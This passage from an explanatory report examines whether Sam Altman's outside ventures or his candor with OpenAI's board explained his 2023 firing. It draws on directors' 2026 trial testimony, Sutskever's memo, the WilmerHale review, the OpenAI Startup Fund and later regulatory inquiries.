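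Altman has sometimes kept his own money out of such deals. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup that he helped found. He sits on the startup's board but owns no shares in it.

On this evidence, a director in 2023 would have been right to want a full list of Altman's investments and firm rules about how he could promote them inside OpenAI. He repeatedly brought OpenAI and its investors together with companies he partly owned, even after a crisis in which that habit had reportedly bothered his board. The evidence does not show that he ever made OpenAI accept a bad deal.

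### The inquiries and OpenAI's stock offering

In a letter to Altman dated May 8, 2026, Comer asked for a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer or a similar official, along with documents about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. He set a deadline of May 22. He did not ask in the letter for testimony from Altman himself, although The Decoder reported that he had demanded it. He also did not ask for records of the board's deliberations in November 2023, so even a complete reply might not settle whether the ventures influenced the vote. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly, and Comer's committee does not appear to have announced any findings.

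The letter also raised a new point about Brockman, who chaired the board until the day of the firing. Evidence in Musk's lawsuit had shown that Brockman holds stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. The letter does not say when he acquired them. If he already had them in 2023, the board's chairman had a financial tie to the chief executive he was supposed to supervise.

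On May 12, state attorneys general, almost certainly ten of them, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, about OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. The Star lists ten signatories, all Republicans, and Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) also gives ten, including Montana's Austin Knudsen. The Decoder counted six, all of whom are on The Star's list.

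The attorneys general argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI because the funds hold pooled investments that would include its shares. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and asked the SEC to make sure that OpenAI disclosed his direct and indirect holdings in its business partners. They also wanted OpenAI to list every deal in which he had sought its support for a company he partly owned, and to explain how the board had handled each one. It is sensible for an investor to want this information. The SEC declined to comment on the letter.

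Fortune (2026) reported that in June OpenAI filed confidentially for the offering. A confidential filing lets the SEC review a draft before the public can read it, so anything OpenAI has written there about Altman's investments remains private. The same report described an investigation of OpenAI by several states, which concerns possible harm to users and is separate from the attorneys general's letter.

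In September OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). It now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1. It must first publish a prospectus, and American securities rules require companies to describe significant recent transactions in which their executives have a material interest. The prospectus should therefore reveal more about Helion than OpenAI has published so far, though probably little about what the directors knew in 2023.

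## The view that the firing was about honesty with the board

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, three of the four directors who fired Altman, have since explained the decision under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Their testimony is better evidence than the anonymous reports about the ventures, and it largely supports what the board said at the time. They accuse Altman of hiding or misstating things about OpenAI's products, its safety checks and the directors themselves. The OpenAI Startup Fund is the only one of his outside interests that clearly features in their complaints.

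### What the directors accused him of

Toner gave her first long account on a podcast in May 2024. According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors took so long to act because he could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation. Reports about Q* had suggested that a technical breakthrough frightened the directors, which she denied.

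Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which nobody told the board about in advance. She found out from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her, because she was used to a poorly informed board (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*). Shivon Zilis, then also a director, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about it. Zilis has children with Musk and shared his lawyers at the trial, but she and Toner agree on this point. Still, Altman did not say anything false about the launch, and he may simply have misjudged what the directors would want to know.

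The complaints about safety reviews are more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new models and features before release. In 2025 Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published an account of the firing based on insiders' recollections. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

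A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. This is one of the better-supported accusations against Altman because Murati heard the claim directly from him.

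The last incident began in October 2023, a few weeks before the firing, when Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with its rival Anthropic's. Altman was angry, and Toner says he began lying to other directors to push her off the board. McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. The directors complained that he had invented one colleague's opinion to influence another. Wanting Toner gone was not dishonest in itself, and Sutskever, who thought the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, also supported her removal at one point.

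Altman had also tried to remove D'Angelo. In April 2023 he emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because D'Angelo's company Quora offered a product, Poe, that ran on language models from OpenAI and its competitors. In a deposition quoted in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner said she was surprised, because the directors had already discussed conflicts in some detail and decided that only close involvement with a company training its own advanced models was disqualifying, and Poe did not train any. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director.

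By that standard, a chip or fusion company would not have disqualified Altman from the board either. But the directors were thinking about rivals, and the standard did not cover a chief executive who raised money for his own companies or recommended them to OpenAI as suppliers. Still, it suggests that they did not see every business interest in AI as a problem.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever put many of these complaints in a 52-page memo to his fellow directors Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which covers his questioning on October 1, 2025, he confirmed sending it. The memo's first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire him.

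One of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, most or all of which came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected that Altman, if he learned of the directors' discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". This helps explain why the board gave Altman no warning or chance to answer.

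OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, exposed the memo's main weakness, which was its reliance on second-hand accounts. Sutskever had not checked Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo with Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He had named several people the directors might want to interview, but he didn't know whether anyone had interviewed them. He testified that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, but nothing that changed his view.

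Some of what the directors believed therefore came from Murati, so their agreement on those points isn't independent confirmation. The directors experienced the ChatGPT launch, the misquoting of McCauley and the discovery about the Startup Fund directly, so those points don't depend on her in the same way.

Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year, but considered it impossible until enough directors had left that the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. His doubts therefore began by about autumn 2022, before the fundraising for Tigris and the cut in his own responsibilities. Neither can have been his original motive, although either could have made him more determined.

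### What they said under oath about the ventures

Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause", CBS News reported. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) listed as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that OpenAI's senior leaders had raised. Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the memo.

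These witnesses have interests of their own. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had gone badly for them, and Murati now runs another AI company. Sutskever also runs one, but he still owns OpenAI shares, and his vested stake was worth about $4 billion at the time of the firing. He had a financial reason to protect the company's reputation, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible. He signed the letter asking for Altman's return because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, and he has not said that he stopped believing the accusations.

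In the trial coverage and the unsealed parts of the depositions, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever do not name Tigris, the device with Ive or Rain AI as a reason for the firing. McCauley agreed to six incidents that a lawyer put to her: the ChatGPT launch, the GPT-4 approvals, the India test, the claim about GPT-4 Turbo, the misquotation about Toner, and Altman's slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board. Sutskever's memo comes nearest to the ventures, in a line saying that Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, had pushed him out for creating chaos and "starting lots of new projects", among other things. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. The complaint was about bad management, with no mention of conflicts of interest.

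This silence is fairly good evidence, because Musk's lawyers would have wanted a former director to say that the board had fired Altman over his investments. They were trying to show that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves, and they pressed Altman about his stakes in Helion and Reddit. But the court unsealed only parts of the depositions, and witnesses answer the questions that lawyers ask. D'Angelo's account would be especially useful, since he asked the first questions about the Startup Fund.

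Zilis did name one outside venture, Helion, in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She testified that a possible deal between Helion and OpenAI had concerned her because it "felt super out of left field" to bet on a speculative technology. She had left the board months before the vote, so her testimony doesn't show that the four directors who fired Altman objected to any of his ventures.

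Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). The Mendocino Voice's account of his cross-examination reports that he also said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. Misunderstanding could plausibly explain the ChatGPT launch, and perhaps the GPT-4 approvals if he was confused about what the safety board had agreed to. It is harder to see how misunderstanding explains why he attributed to McCauley an opinion that she says she never gave. The trial did not settle who was right, because the jury rejected Musk's claims as filed too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

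### The Lightcap memo and the WilmerHale review

Two statements from OpenAI appear at first to rule out the ventures as a reason for the firing. In his memo to staff, Lightcap denied that malfeasance or the company's business practices had led to it. The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion in March 2024, after an investigation for the new board.

WilmerHale was much better placed to know the directors' reasons than Lightcap, who was not on the board. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that the firm's lawyers examined 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives and advisers. Sutskever was one of the people they interviewed.

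According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trent between the old board and Altman had led to the firing. It ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and the company's statements to investors, customers and partners as causes. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had not realized how badly the firing would destabilize the company and had not let Altman respond to their concerns first.

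WilmerHale did not list Altman's personal investments among the causes it ruled out, so its summary does not clear his ventures. The exclusion for "OpenAI's finances" covers the company's money, not his. WilmerHale also ruled out OpenAI's statements to investors, but what Altman told investors about Tigris was arguably not a statement by OpenAI.

The summary of WilmerHale's review also ruled out product safety as a reason for the firing, although several of the incidents that directors later described involved safety reviews. The two are consistent if the directors were less worried that GPT-4 was dangerous than that Altman had told them something untrue about its approval. WilmerHale could then have classed the matter as a loss of trust. But it could have classed an undisclosed investment the same way, so the summary cannot show whether undisclosed investments contributed to that loss.

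The phrase in the summary could describe either a misunderstanding or a long series of lies. Gerut noted that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. Zilis later complained at the trial that OpenAI had never told the public what really happened.

There is also some dispute about the independence of Taylor and Summers, who commissioned and oversaw the review. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman. Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the firing, and she recalled that Taylor may have mentioned their long acquaintance as a possible conflict. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. OpenAI announced that Altman was rejoining the board on the same day it published the summary. None of this shows that the findings were wrong, but the new directors had good reason to want the matter closed, and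 they decided how much of the review the public would see.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The two explanations of the firing overlap most in the case of the Startup Fund, which OpenAI announced in 2021 to invest in young AI companies. Altman owned the $175 million fund, but it had OpenAI's name on it, so a director might reasonably have assumed that it belonged to OpenAI.

The directors learned by accident that Altman owned the fund. At a dinner, some founders and investors asked D'Angelo how it was structured and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. D'Angelo then emailed Altman and the other directors to ask, and Altman's ownership came up in the exchange that followed.

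Toner said in her deposition that the directors were at first concerned that OpenAI was contributing to the fund and lending its engineers' time and expertise to the startups the fund backed, while the profits might never reach OpenAI's investors. After they learned of Altman's role, they were also concerned that he had not disclosed it, since he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI.

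Altman answers that he owned the fund only in a legal sense. He testified that he never received any money from it (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*). He said he temporarily held the position of general partner, the party that manages a venture fund and legally controls it. He said this was because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and giving the position to one of the others would have had bad tax consequences.

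A general partner usually takes a share of the profits, but Altman says he took nothing. If he is right, Toner was mistaken to say that he had a "financial stake", and the conflict was much smaller than it looked. Controlling the $175 million fund still let him influence which startups got money and help from OpenAI. "Temporarily" also understates how long the arrangement lasted, since he gave up control only in 2024, some months after the firing.

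Even if Altman's explanation is entirely true, it does not show why the directors had to learn about the arrangement from D'Angelo's questions. He could have told them the tax reason in a minute at a board meeting in 2021. He may have thought of the ownership as paperwork and forgotten that others would see it differently. That would be careless rather than deceitful, but either way the directors needed to know who owned the fund.

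It is unclear how much the fund influenced the vote. Hagey included it among the reasons the directors came to distrust Altman, and Toner discussed it under oath, but it was not one of the six incidents put to McCauley. It was probably part of the same pattern as the other incidents, and it is the only outside interest that a voting director is known to have described that way in her own name.

### Would disclosure have been enough?

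If the directors cared only about candor, Altman could have kept all his ventures by fully disclosing them, but disclosure would have given the directors more to object to if they opposed the ventures themselves.

The press reported Altman's talks with Ive seven weeks before the firing, so directors who disliked the idea of him building a device outside OpenAI had time to tell him. None of Toner, McCauley or Sutskever has described doing so, which fits the view that the firing was about honesty better than the view that it was about the ventures themselves. But the fundraising was still private, so a director could have been relaxed about the talks in September and alarmed in November to learn that Altman was raising billions for a separate company.

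An episode from Toner's deposition is a cleaner test, although it didn't involve a venture. Altman told the directors that he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to return to the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo said it seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Although Altman had been open about the plan, Toner still took it as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". But the board heard about it in time to deal with it through an ordinary conversation.

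If Altman had told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, the fund might not have contributed to his firing. The directors would still have asked whether it was fair to OpenAI's investors, since that concern did not depend on who owned it. But they could then have asked for a different owner or a share of the profits for OpenAI, and boards rarely fire a chief executive over that kind of disagreement.

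Disclosure would have worked less well by November 2023. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. If he had given them a complete list of his investments, they would have had to decide whether to believe it was complete.
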